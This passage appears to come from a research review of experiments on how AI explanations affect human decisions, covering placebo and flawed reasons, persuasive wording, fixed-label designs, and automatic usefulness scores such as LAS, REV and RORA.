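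In *Graphionale*, participants may not have needed to infer the label. The 204 participants solved verbal or visual problems and saw the reasons as either text or a diagram of linked statements. On verbal problems, people with diagrams followed wrong answers 14.4 percentage points less often than people with text (p = 0.033). On visual problems, they corrected errors 23.3 points less often and rejected right answers 18.6 points more often (p < 0.001 for both).

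The study describes its rationales as having no explicit recommendation, but the prompt that generated them called for a final conclusion that "states the chosen answer", and one of its examples was "answer: choice 5". Unless the interface removed these conclusions, people saw the answer together with the reasons for it. The comparison between text and diagrams may still be fair, because both came from the same argument, but a conclusion may be easier to spot in a heading than in a diagram. This could partly explain why people with diagrams rejected more right answers on visual problems. Because no group saw the answer alone, the study also can't show what the reasons added to it.

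### Evidence for and against each option

Some designs list evidence on both sides instead of arguing for one answer. Kornowicz (2024) tested this with 375 people in Germany in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*. Participants saw facts about four individuals, such as age and education, and estimated the probability that each earned more than the median income. Bars and text showed which facts counted for and against a high income according to a statistical model.

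The study tested all four combinations of with or without the label and with or without the evidence, plus a group that could open the evidence on request. The table gives Brier scores, which measure error, so lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Group | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 |
| AI's estimate only | 77 | 0.173 |
| Evidence only | 64 | 0.185 |
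| AI's estimate and evidence | 81 | 0.201 |
| Evidence on request | 91 | 0.230 |

The groups did not differ significantly after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.154). On average, evidence slightly helped people who had no estimate from the AI and slightly hurt those who had one. This interaction is about 1.8 standard errors from zero, so it could be due to chance. The study also had little chance of finding a benefit, because a person who copied the AI's estimates exactly (scoring 0.178) would have beaten the group without AI by only 0.022.

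People who saw only the evidence could roughly infer the AI's estimate by comparing the bars, which showed how strongly each fact pushed that estimate up or down. In the group that had to open the evidence to see it, only 57 of 91 people opened it for all four individuals.

Le and colleagues, by contrast, found that people estimated house prices better when they saw evidence for every price range but no prediction. Kornowicz points out that the two studies differed in several ways, including the task, the number of cases, the pay and whether some evidence appeared by default. Their conflicting results therefore don't show which way of presenting evidence works better.

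*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* compared five groups with a total of 290 people. Participants saw 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present among them, some with help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Discrimination did not differ significantly between the groups, but the amount of evidence people required did:

| Display | Change in *c*, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
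| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and a tool for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Evidence without a recommendation | −0.09, not significant |

A lower *c* here means people were more willing to say the theme was present, regardless of what the AI recommended. This shift may have been an improvement, although the paper calls it a hidden bias. The baseline in the paper's statistical model was 1.16, well to the cautious side of the neutral threshold of zero. If people without AI were really that cautious, the recommendations moved them closer to neutral.

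It is also unclear whether leaving out the recommendation prevented the shift, because the difference between −0.09 and −0.19 is less than two standard errors. There is better evidence that the explanation had its own effect, since adding it to the recommendation lowered the threshold by another 0.15, or about 2.5 standard errors. But the display that combined them also included information about uncertainty, which could account for part of the change.

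People who were not shown a recommendation could explore the evidence and the AI's uncertainty, both of which can reveal the answer the AI favours. They also took longer per judgment (48.5 seconds) than people who saw only the recommendation (28.9 seconds).

### Checking whether readers can guess the label

To interpret any of these designs, researchers need to know how well readers can guess the hidden label. They can test this with a separate group of readers who don't make the decisions, because asking the decision makers to guess would draw their attention to the AI's answer and might change what they do.

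A separate group of readers would guess the AI's answer. Some would see only the case, and others would also see the AI's explanation with the answer label removed. The researchers would pay both groups for matching the AI rather than for being right. The group without the explanation is necessary because people can often guess the AI's answer by solving the problem themselves.

Suppose readers correctly guess the AI's answer about a contract 45% of the time from the contract alone and 90% of the time when they also see the AI's reasoning. The reasoning has then raised their accuracy by 45 of a possible 55 percentage points. Researchers should report cases where the AI's answer is wrong separately, because readers are less likely to guess a wrong answer by solving the problem correctly.

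Even if readers can often guess the label from the text, decision makers may not have copied it, because a good argument can persuade people while also making its conclusion easy to guess. But if the text doesn't help readers guess the label, copying probably doesn't explain the text's effect on decisions.

When readers can usually guess the AI's answer from its explanation, a study could show another group of decision makers only those guesses, for example "90% of readers think the AI answered 'contradicts'". If people who see the explanation still do better than this group, they are probably getting something from it besides the answer.

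### What masking removes

Researchers can make the label harder to guess by masking parts of the text, but in the contract example this also removed the reason. Masking can also remove words such as "clearly", which show how sure the AI is. If the text explains why the other answers are wrong, researchers have to mask those reasons too, because a reader could otherwise work out the label by elimination.

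Masking a diagnosis can do even more damage. A lay reader learns something useful about moles from the sentence "Irregular borders are typical of melanoma." If a blank replaces "melanoma", the reader no longer learns what irregular borders mean, and the task may become guessing the missing word.

Researchers can measure this damage by showing the label to two groups, one with the full text and the other with the masked text. Both groups know the AI's answer, so a difference between them must come from something else that the mask removed or disrupted. If people score 76% with the full text and 71% with the masked text, masking has lowered the score by 5 points. A low score in the text-only group could then be partly due to the damaged text rather than the missing label.

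## What happens when the answer stays fixed and the reasoning changes?

In the radiology experiment, a new prompt changed both GPT-4's diagnoses and its reasons, so their effects were hard to separate. Researchers can avoid this by giving every group the same label for the same case and changing only the text. In the earlier notation, they measure *Y*(*a*, *t*₂) − *Y*(*a*, *t*₁), where *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the two texts shown with label *a*. Apart from chance, any difference must come from the text.

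Even when the answer stays fixed, the two explanations may differ in several ways at once, such as length, tone and number of reasons. Some of the AI's answers also need to be wrong, because otherwise the experiment can't measure how well people tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Reasons without content

The strictest control for the presence of text is a placebo, a text that looks like an explanation but gives no useful information. The idea comes from an experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copier. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed when given no reason, 94% agreed when the researcher said they were in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies".

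Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested this with a diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch to all of them. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw placebo explanations and ten saw real ones.

Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did. Trust ratings were also mostly higher with either kind of explanation. However, the groups are small, and an exact test comparing none out of ten with four out of ten gives p = 0.09.

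The placebo also had some content. It included a promise that people would "reach the best result" with the recommended meal, since the algorithm had calculated it. The four people in the placebo group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so the promise may have persuaded them. The real explanations were often longer and also stated how certain the system was, and the four people who chose the salad after seeing them gave that certainty as their reason. Because the choice had no right answer, the study can only show whether people accepted the recommendation.

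Even so, Eiband and colleagues make a good case for using placebos as a baseline. If real reasons help more than a label alone but no more than a placebo, their content probably isn't what helped.

A placebo explanation can also lower people's opinion of a system. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. An empty reason may reassure people while an irrelevant one puts them off, so researchers should check how people interpret a placebo before treating it as neutral.

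Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, tested explanations that sounded plausible but had no connection to how the AI worked. Eighty people guessed whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then saw an AI's predictions with or without such explanations. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave explanations. Reported trust was higher with explanations, but only 31 of the 80 people completed the trust questionnaire.

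This experiment did not hold the label fixed. The software chose each person's labels based on their first answers, so that the AI would be right on exactly five of ten songs. Under its rules, someone who started with six right answers would get two helpful corrections and three harmful ones, while someone who started with seven would get one helpful correction and also three harmful ones. The group with explanations started more accurate (70% against 63%), so on average it probably had less to gain from following the AI.

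### Flawed reasons for right answers

Researchers can also test wrong explanations rather than placebos, which have no content. In *Don’t Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants judged six buildings alone, then twelve with their assigned help, then six more alone. GPT-4o supplied the labels and explanations, and the researchers made sure every label was correct. The flawed explanations described features of one of the other styles.

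| Group (40 people each) | Accuracy before | With help | Afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 54.2% | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Label only | 51.6% | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Label and sound reasons | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Label and flawed reasons | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% |

The first column follows from the published gains between the first and last tests.

People who had help were 6.5 points more accurate when given sound reasons than when given flawed ones (p = 0.021). They were 1.9 points less accurate with flawed reasons than with the label alone, a difference that could easily be chance. Accuracy here is the share of correct labels that people accepted, so the experiment can't show whether sound reasons would also have made them accept more wrong labels.

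Keeping the answer fixed while changing the reasoning also penalises sensible doubt. Someone who reads about Georgian features under the correct label "Art Deco" has some reason to suspect the label, and the text may even point to "Georgian" as the answer. If they reject the label for that reason, they get the question wrong even though they read the text carefully.

Spitzer and colleagues also conclude that flawed reasons left people worse at the task once the AI was gone. On the last test, people who had seen flawed reasons scored 9.2 points lower than those who had seen sound ones, but they had already scored 6.7 points lower on the first test, before the AI was introduced. Scores rose by 11.2 points in the flawed-reasons group and 13.7 points in the sound-reasons group, and these gains did not differ significantly (p = 0.971).

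There is better evidence that flawed reasons made people worse at describing the styles. When participants described each style in writing, those who had seen flawed reasons scored 54.6 out of 100, against 62.4 for those who had seen only labels (p = 0.046). Those who had seen sound reasons scored 60.0, so sound reasons did not clearly improve on labels alone.

### Flawed reasons for right and wrong answers

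In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one social situation, as a picture with a short description, and an AI's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Half the AI's verdicts were correct, meaning they matched the answer agreed by the dataset's annotators, and half were wrong. Some of the reasoning had a planted error, which was a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants said whether they saw an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict from 1 to 7.

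| Reasoning | Agreement, right verdict | Agreement, wrong verdict | Gap | Reported an error, right verdict | Reported an error, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 5.86 | 2.54 | 3.32 | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 5.15 | 2.81 | 2.34 | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 4.62 | 2.45 | 2.17 | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 4.68 | 2.07 | 2.61 | 51% | 78% |

With omissions, people agreed less with right verdicts and slightly more with wrong ones. The gap between the two fell by about a point, or about four standard errors judging by the published intervals. These changes partly cancel when averaged over right and wrong verdicts. Average agreement was 4.00 with omissions and 4.21 without a planted error, which Park and colleagues describe as largely unchanged.

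However, the planted errors may not be the cause. Each situation appeared with only one kind of reasoning, so people who read reasoning with omissions judged different situations from people who read intact reasoning, and some situations may have had more obvious answers. With this design, the statistical model can't fully correct for differences between situations. The label was fixed in the sense that right and wrong verdicts were equally common in every group, but a cleaner test would have shown each situation with all four kinds of reasoning.

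Park and colleagues also argue that people scrutinise reasoning less when they agree with the verdict. People reported fewer planted errors when the verdict was right, but they also reported fewer errors where none had been planted (false alarms). For omissions, the reporting rate exceeded the false-alarm rate by 27 points when the verdict was right (31% against 4%) and by 21 points when it was wrong (48% against 27%). So people were less ready to report an error when the verdict was right, but apparently no worse at noticing one. Some false alarms on wrong verdicts may have been justified, since an argument for a wrong verdict usually contains an error.

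The effect of tone needs the same caution. People reported errors in 50.4% of cases when the reasoning used words such as "might", and in 40.5% when it used words such as "definitely". Agreement hardly changed (3.70 and 3.78). These percentages appear to include cases where the reasoning was intact, so the confident tone may have made people miss real errors, raise fewer false alarms, or both.

### More persuasive wording

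In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 participants to predict either whether a person had a high income or whether a student would pass a class. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction. Others also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

To keep the label fixed, the researchers used only cases where the prediction was the same across all three styles. This was true for 56 of 58 people in the income data and 55 of 58 students. The explanations were also similar in length and difficulty.

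Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays (p = 0.44). People followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03), and possibly with somewhat persuasive ones too (p < 0.09). Extremely persuasive explanations did not clearly increase how often people followed the AI, perhaps because they included exaggerated and manipulative language. Adding an explanation therefore affected how often people followed the AI more than making the explanation more persuasive did.

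On yes-or-no questions, each extra right label that people accept adds a correct decision, and each extra wrong one removes a correct decision. If acceptance and accuracy both refer to shares of all decisions, then

extra wrong labels accepted = ½ × (rise in acceptance − rise in accuracy).

Suppose an explanation raises acceptance by 6 points without changing accuracy, and the AI is right 70% of the time. Half of the extra acceptances, or 3 points, must be of wrong labels. Wrong labels are rarer, so the acceptance rate rises by 3 / 0.3 = 10 points for wrong labels but only 3 / 0.7 = 4.3 points for right ones, which means people have become worse at telling the two apart.

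Marusich and colleagues saw a similar pattern in an exploratory analysis, where acceptance rose largely because people accepted more wrong predictions. But the data aren't enough to establish this firmly. If acceptance had risen by 6 points for both right and wrong predictions, accuracy would have risen by 2.4 points. With about 1,600 decisions per display, the difference in accuracy between two displays has a standard error of at least 1.6 points, so the experiment could easily have missed such a rise.

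### One reason or three

Longer explanations might persuade people simply by containing more arguments. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested this with 752 people who screened job candidates. Participants decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both had the candidate's education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a personality score, and the researchers told them the AI didn't have it.

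Gemini 2.5 Pro made one recommendation for each candidate. The extensive text gave three lines of reasoning for it, and the brief text gave only the first. Participants who saw no reasoning watched an "AI is thinking" animation for as long as the brief text took to appear, so waiting time can't explain the difference between those two groups.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement, first 20 candidates | Agreement, next 20 | Gain in accuracy from the first 20 to the next 20 |
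|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Three lines of reasoning were hardly more persuasive than one. When people had the personality score, either version raised agreement with the AI by about 4 points (p < 0.001 for both), and the score improved accuracy less when people saw reasoning. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning led people to make less use of information the AI lacked.

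Extensive reasoning could have produced this result by making people more willing to follow the AI, even if they were just as able to tell when it was right. The researchers designed the task so that the AI would be more accurate than people without the personality score and less accurate than people with it. A small shift towards the AI would therefore raise accuracy on the first 20 candidates, judged without the score, and lower it on the next 20, judged with it. Part of the reduction in the gain would then come from higher accuracy on the first 20. Extensive reasoning reduced the gain by 3.2 points, so if it raised accuracy on the first 20 by 1 point, it lowered accuracy on the next 20 by only 2.2 points.

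### Reasons for, against or both

The studies so far tested text that supported the AI's answer. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue for and against the same answer. They took 100 everyday questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and picked one right and one wrong answer to each. People then rated how plausible a single answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading reasons for it, reasons against it or both.

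The answer being rated stayed the same, but it wasn't an AI's recommendation and nobody had to choose between answers. The experiment therefore measures how arguments affect belief, apart from any deference to an AI's verdict. The averages below give equal weight to the two sets of 50 questions:

| What people read | Right answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
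| Reasons for | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| Reasons against | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| Both | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

Reasons in favour made wrong answers seem more plausible, as one would expect, but they made right answers seem less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious can raise doubts about it. Compared with giving no reasons, giving reasons for, reasons against, or both brought the ratings of right and wrong answers closer together. Giving both narrowed the gap least.

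This result is less encouraging than the one for two-sided explanations in Palod and colleagues' study, but participants in that study faced exam problems they could hardly solve, while participants in this one already had good intuitions. The baseline is the weakest part of the design, because the ratings without reasons came from an earlier study. Comparing only the groups that read reasons avoids this problem, and in that comparison the two-sided text leads by only 0.12 to 0.17 points.

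A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean worse choices either. If reading both sides pulls all ratings towards the middle, people may still rank the right answer first. Testing that would require them to choose between answers.

### Explanations alongside the evidence

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants saw the same eight claims with the same AI verdicts, half of which were wrong. For each claim, they could either use the verdict or do more research. Everyone saw the AI's certainty as a percentage. One group also read reasons for the verdict, another read what made the AI more or less certain of it, and a third got no explanation.

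| What people saw | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 | −0.12 |
| The same, with reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 | −0.22 |
| The same, with reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 | −0.05 |

The values of *d′* and *c* were calculated from the published percentages. Discrimination was practically the same in all three groups. People seem slightly more willing to use a verdict when they read reasons for it, but the differences in use were not significant (p = 0.164), and the effect of explanation type did not differ significantly between right and wrong verdicts (p = 0.909). A moderate effect is still possible, because the experiment could not reliably detect a difference of about 11 points, in either direction, between two groups in how much more often they used right verdicts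 than wrong ones.

Everyone could also open the two documents behind each verdict. Among people without a written explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. The explanations may therefore have let people judge the verdicts about as well while reading less. In a system that doesn't provide the evidence, the same explanations could have a different effect. Warren and colleagues argue that access to evidence is one reason their explanations did not increase overreliance.

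The certainty figure affected people more than the explanations did. People used 62.6% of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty. But the researchers had balanced the claims so that verdicts with high certainty were wrong as often as the rest, which made the figure useless for judging which verdicts were right. Some figures were also odd. For example, a reader could reasonably take a verdict of "False" with 31% certainty to mean that the claim was probably true.

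### Are artificial texts a fair test?

The main objection to these designs is that no deployed system would produce such texts. Warren and colleagues edited explanations to equalise their length. Palta and colleagues used the model whose reasons four people had found most convincing. Chen and colleagues asked Gemini to condense its reasoning into text that supported a clear decision. This probably removed the doubts and changes of direction in a raw reasoning trace, so their results may apply to tidy summaries but not to full traces.

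A more serious problem is that a fixed label can break the link between bad reasons and wrong answers. Suppose a deployed system gives flawed reasons for 60% of its wrong labels and 10% of its right ones. People accept 90% of labels with sound reasons and 70% of those with flawed reasons, whether or not the label is right. They will then accept

right labels: 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 70% = 88%

wrong labels: 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 70% = 78%.

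Noticing flaws in an AI's reasoning helps people avoid wrong labels. But if an experimenter plants flaws equally often under right and wrong labels, people who notice them will accept both kinds of label at the same rate, and flawed reasoning will seem to make them trust the AI less without helping them tell right labels from wrong ones. If flaws appear only under right labels, as in Spitzer and colleagues' study, noticing them will only lower accuracy.

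Researchers defend artificial texts because natural ones make it hard to tell what caused people's decisions. A deployed system's worse explanations often come with worse answers, less confident wording and harder cases. If people then reject the label, any of these could be the reason. Park and colleagues make this argument for planting one error at a time, but accept that real reasoning may contain subtler errors or several at once. They also examined reasoning from six models and found that the most common errors were omissions, which people most often missed in the experiment and would probably meet in practice.

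Researchers can combine the two kinds of evidence. In the example, the rates of 90% and 70% would come from an experiment with planted flaws, and the rates of 60% and 10% from inspecting the system's ordinary output. Together, these rates predict how people will respond to the real system if people react to natural flaws as they did to planted ones. Their reactions may change with experience, because people who learn that flawed reasons usually accompany wrong labels may start to reject more of the labels that come with flawed reasons.

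## Can the useful information in an explanation be measured without a full experiment?

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and small ones often miss real effects. So researchers have looked for ways to estimate in advance how much an explanation could help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) calculates how much a perfect reader could gain from an explanation. Other researchers give the explanation to a computer model that stands in for the person.

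### What an ideal reader could gain

Guo and colleagues start from a well-defined decision problem of the kind Hullman and colleagues call for. It has a state *s*, which is the truth the person doesn't know, a set of possible actions *a*, and a payoff *u*(*a*, *s*) for each combination of the two. The person also sees signals, such as the case, the AI's label or an explanation. If we know how often each signal *v* occurs with each state, the best expected score anyone can reach with signals *V* is

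*R*(*V*) = Σᵥ *p*(*v*) × maxₐ Σₛ *p*(*s* | *v*) *u*(*a*, *s*).

In words, the ideal reader works out the chances after seeing the signal and picks the action with the highest expected payoff.

Suppose a legal assistant has to decide whether each of 100 contracts forbids sharing information with consultants, and earns one point per right answer. Only two clauses matter:

| Clause 4 limits disclosure | Clause 9 makes an exception | Contracts | Contracts that forbid the sharing |
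|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 50 | 45 |
| Yes | Yes | 20 | 4 |
| No | No | 30 | 3 |

Without looking at a contract, an ideal reader would always answer "forbids" and be right 52 times. After reading the whole contract, the same reader would answer "forbids" only for the first group and be right 45 + 16 + 27 = 88 times. Guo and colleagues call this 36-point difference the theoretical value of explanation. It is the most anyone could gain from understanding the contracts better, so it is the same for every explanation.

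Suppose the system can show one of two explanations. Explanation A quotes clause 4, and explanation B reports whether clause 9 makes an exception. Assistants who see only the contract and the AI's label rely on clause 4 and overlook clause 9.

| What the ideal reader knows | Best score |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the contract | 52% |
| Explanation A | 76% |
| Explanation B | 64% |
| The assistants' answers | 76% |
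| The assistants' answers and explanation A | 76% |
| The assistants' answers and explanation B | 88% |
| The whole contract | 88% |

By itself, A is worth 24 points and B is worth 12. But the assistants already use everything in A, so only B can raise their score, by the 12 points they lack. Guo and colleagues call this possible gain an explanation's human-complementary value. They calculate it by giving the ideal reader people's own answers, then adding the explanation and measuring how much the best possible score rises.

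The behavioural value is the change in real people's scores when they see the explanation. If assistants score 76% without B and 81% with it, its behavioural value is 5 percentage points, less than half of what they could have gained. Only this value requires an experiment in which people see explanations. The human-complementary value requires a group of people working without them, and the theoretical value requires only cases with known answers.

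All of these values depend on the payoff. Suppose wrongly sharing information costs the firm £100 and wrongly refusing costs £10. Sharing is cheaper on average only if the chance that the contract forbids it is below 10/110, or about 9%. In the example this chance is never below 10%, so the ideal reader would always refuse, and neither explanation could improve the decision.

### Why the text adds nothing for an ideal reader

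An ideal reader who has the contract gains nothing from A or B. Guo and colleagues prove this for any explanation *z* that the system computes from the case *x* and the label *ŷ*. Once the reader knows *x* and *ŷ*, there is only one possible *z*, so

*p*(*s* | *x*, *ŷ*, *z*) = *p*(*s* | *x*, *ŷ*).

The chances and the best action stay the same. The label also adds no information if the reader has everything the AI used to produce it. Language models often choose their words partly at random, but this doesn't affect the argument because the random choices carry no information about the contract.

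The proof implies that if an explanation depends only on the case and a fixed model, any benefit must come from the limits of real readers. An ideal reader notices clause 9 every time and knows that 16 of the 20 contracts with such an exception allow the sharing. A language model may have learned something like this in training, and its explanation could teach it to an assistant who didn't know. If the system also looks up recent court decisions, its text can contain information that isn't in the case, and even an ideal reader could benefit.

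Guo and colleagues describe how explanations could help people with different limits. Someone who takes in only part of a long contract may find a short explanation easier to use. Someone who knows the relevant facts but chooses inconsistently may use the explanation to judge whether the label is right. Someone who doesn't know how contracts, labels and right answers are related can't use an explanation in either way, and would need to be told directly how likely the AI is to be right.

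On these grounds, Guo and colleagues reject Fok and Weld's view that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. A general warning that the AI is unreliable on contracts with exceptions doesn't help anyone verify a particular answer, but it could prompt the assistant to reread clause 9.

### A second look at two experiments

Real texts are harder to analyse because hardly any two are the same. If every review in a dataset is unique, a reader who has perfectly learned the data scores 100%. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar reviews and similar explanations. They choose the groups so that the ideal reader scores almost as well on new reviews as on those it learned from.

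They used this method on Lai and Tan's experiment with fake hotel reviews, and on Bansal and colleagues' experiment, in which people judged whether beer and book reviews were positive. The table shows how much some of the explanations changed accuracy, compared with AI support without an explanation:

| Task | Explanation | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Heatmap | +10 | 7 to 13 |
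| Hotel reviews | Similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| Hotel reviews | Heatmap of random words | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Beer reviews | Highlights for the likelier label | −1 | −2 to 0 |
| Beer reviews | Highlights for both labels | −2 | −3 to −1 |
| Book reviews | Highlights for the likelier label | +1 | 0 to 2 |
| Book reviews | Highlights for both labels | 0 | −1 to 1 |

On the hotel reviews, people's decisions without explanations captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value. Explanations that showed heatmaps or similar reviews contained roughly 26% to 39% of the missing value. On the beer and book reviews, the explanations contained almost no information that people's decisions didn't already reflect, except for highlights for the more likely label on book reviews.

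Guo and colleagues conclude that their method would have predicted the failure on beer and book reviews. This is plausible, because a pilot study without explanations could provide the necessary answers. But the researchers already knew both results, and two experiments are too few to show how well the method predicts. The grouping could also discard the details that make an explanation useful, which would lead the method to underestimate the useful information in it.

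The hotel reviews also show that an explanation can raise accuracy with very little useful content. Highlighting random words added 7 points, and the real heatmap added only 3 more. The AI was much more accurate than the people it advised, so almost anything that made them follow it more would have helped. The framework estimates how much people could gain, but it doesn't show whether they gained by using the explanation's content or by deferring to the AI. It also can't predict harm, because extra information never lowers an ideal reader's score. Real people got slightly worse at judging beer reviews when they saw highlights for both labels.

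The meaning of a null result depends on what information people lacked before they saw the explanation. If the explanation contained little information they weren't already using, the experiment provides little evidence about whether people can use explanations, and better wording would probably not have changed the result. If it contained a lot of information they lacked and they still didn't improve, clearer presentation or training might help. An average over many experiments, such as Haag's gain of 0.09 standard deviations, may include both kinds of experiment.

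### Scores that use a model as the reader

Other researchers replace the human reader with a model. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase and colleagues trained a small language model, T5-Base, to predict another AI's label from the case and its explanation. A case scores +1 if T5-Base predicts the label correctly only with the explanation, −1 if only without it, and 0 otherwise.

To adjust for label leakage, Hase and colleagues count an explanation as leaking if the simulator can predict the label from it without seeing the case. Their score, called LAS, gives leaking and non-leaking explanations equal weight, however many there are of each:

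LAS = ½ × (average score of leaking explanations + average score of non-leaking explanations).

For example, the simulator might make these predictions on 100 contracts:

| Explanations | Contracts | Right from the contract alone | Right with the explanation | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 54 | 90 | +0.40 |
| Non-leaking | 10 | 6 | 5 | −0.10 |

Without the adjustment, the explanations seem to add 35 percentage points, because the simulator gets 95 right instead of 60. The LAS is ½ × (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.15, or 15 points.

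The score becomes unstable when few explanations are non-leaking, and it is undefined when there are none. In this example, one more correct prediction among the ten non-leaking cases would raise the score by 5 points. Hase and colleagues estimate that human-written explanations leaked about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in the other.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compare the explanation with an empty one that only restates the question and answer, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They then measure how much the real explanation raises the probability that a model gives to the label:

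REV = log *p*(label | restatement and explanation) − log *p*(label | restatement).

If the explanation raises the probability from 50% to 90%, the score is log(0.9 / 0.5), or 0.59 with natural logarithms. An explanation that adds nothing to the restatement scores 0.

In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues instead train the reader model to ignore leaks. A small model finds the words in the explanation that most easily give away the label, and another model rewrites them to suit each possible label. The reader model is trained on all these versions, so it learns to rely on the parts that don't vary with the label. The score is how much the explanation raises the reader model's log probability for the label, compared with when it is given the case alone.

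Jiang and colleagues tested the three scores on general-knowledge questions with yes-or-no answers:

| Text | LAS | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts written by people | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| The same facts plus the answer | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer restated | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| Answer only | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

The scales differ, so scores can only be compared within a column. If a measure is unaffected by leaked answers, the facts should score about the same with and without the answer, and well above the two texts that contain no reasons. Only RORA's scores fit this pattern, although this was a test of the problem RORA was built to solve.

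### Do the scores predict human benefit?

Hase and two of his colleagues checked LAS by doing the simulator's job themselves on 600 cases. In 159 of these, the explanation had helped the model predict the label, and it helped the human reader in 50 of them (31%). In the other 441, where it had not helped the model, it helped the reader in 55 (12%). Explanations that helped the model were therefore more likely to help the reader, but most of them did not. The three readers were also researchers who knew the subject well, and they were doing a proxy task, predicting a label that an AI or another person had chosen.

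The human checks of REV and RORA relied on ratings by crowdworkers, who judged whether a text supported an answer and how much new information it added. REV ranked four sources of explanations in the same order as the raters did, while LAS reversed two of them. In Jiang and colleagues' later test, the correlation with ratings of individual texts was 0.36 for RORA and 0.05 for REV. But ratings can be poor predictors of decisions, as they were in Palod and colleagues' study.

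These scores also don't depend on whether an explanation leads people to the correct answer. Chen, Brahman and colleagues applied REV to reasons from two language models, GPT-3 and LaMDA. The average scores were similar (0.92 and 0.99), although GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA only 59%. For both models, reasons for wrong answers scored about as high as reasons for right ones. An explanation could therefore get a high REV score and still lead people to accept a wrong label.

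Joshi and colleagues came closer to measuring human benefit, because their participants answered each question before and after reading a model's reasons. A common automatic score, which measures how closely the reasons resemble human-written ones, was almost unrelated to their usefulness (0.041 on a scale from 0 to 1). The team then built GEN-U, a simulated reader that tests whether the reasons help a small language model answer related questions. Its results removed about 23% of the uncertainty about which category of usefulness a set of reasons belonged to.

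Joshi and colleagues also trained a model to write reasons that earned higher GEN-U scores. The share of useful reasons rose from 15% to 17%, and the share of "not useful" ones, which left people with a wrong answer, fell from 44% to 40%. These changes are small, but they reflect how well people answered the questions, not how well they predicted another answer or how they rated the reasons.

### Simulated participants

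Researchers can also simulate the participants in a planned experiment. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) do this by training a separate model on each set of information that participants might see. They tested the method on three tasks: predicting an AI's output, predicting how the output would change if one feature increased, and detecting faults in training data. When two explanations led to very different accuracy in the models, they also did so in people.

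Chen, Johnson and colleagues recommend using this method to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace the test. A model that learns from many solved examples is more like an ideal reader than a busy person. Its success shows that the explanation contains usable information, but people may not find that information. If the model fails, the explanation may well be uninformative, unless people have background knowledge that would help them interpret it.

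Language models can take the participant's role without special training. In another demonstration by Guo and colleagues, the model Qwen3-14B judged whether a second model had been trained on toxic comments, using descriptions of one to five patterns active inside that model. For an ideal reader, three patterns contained nearly all the useful information. Qwen's accuracy rose by 2 points with three patterns and by 4 points with five, so the extra two seem to have helped a limited reader even though they would have added little for an ideal one.

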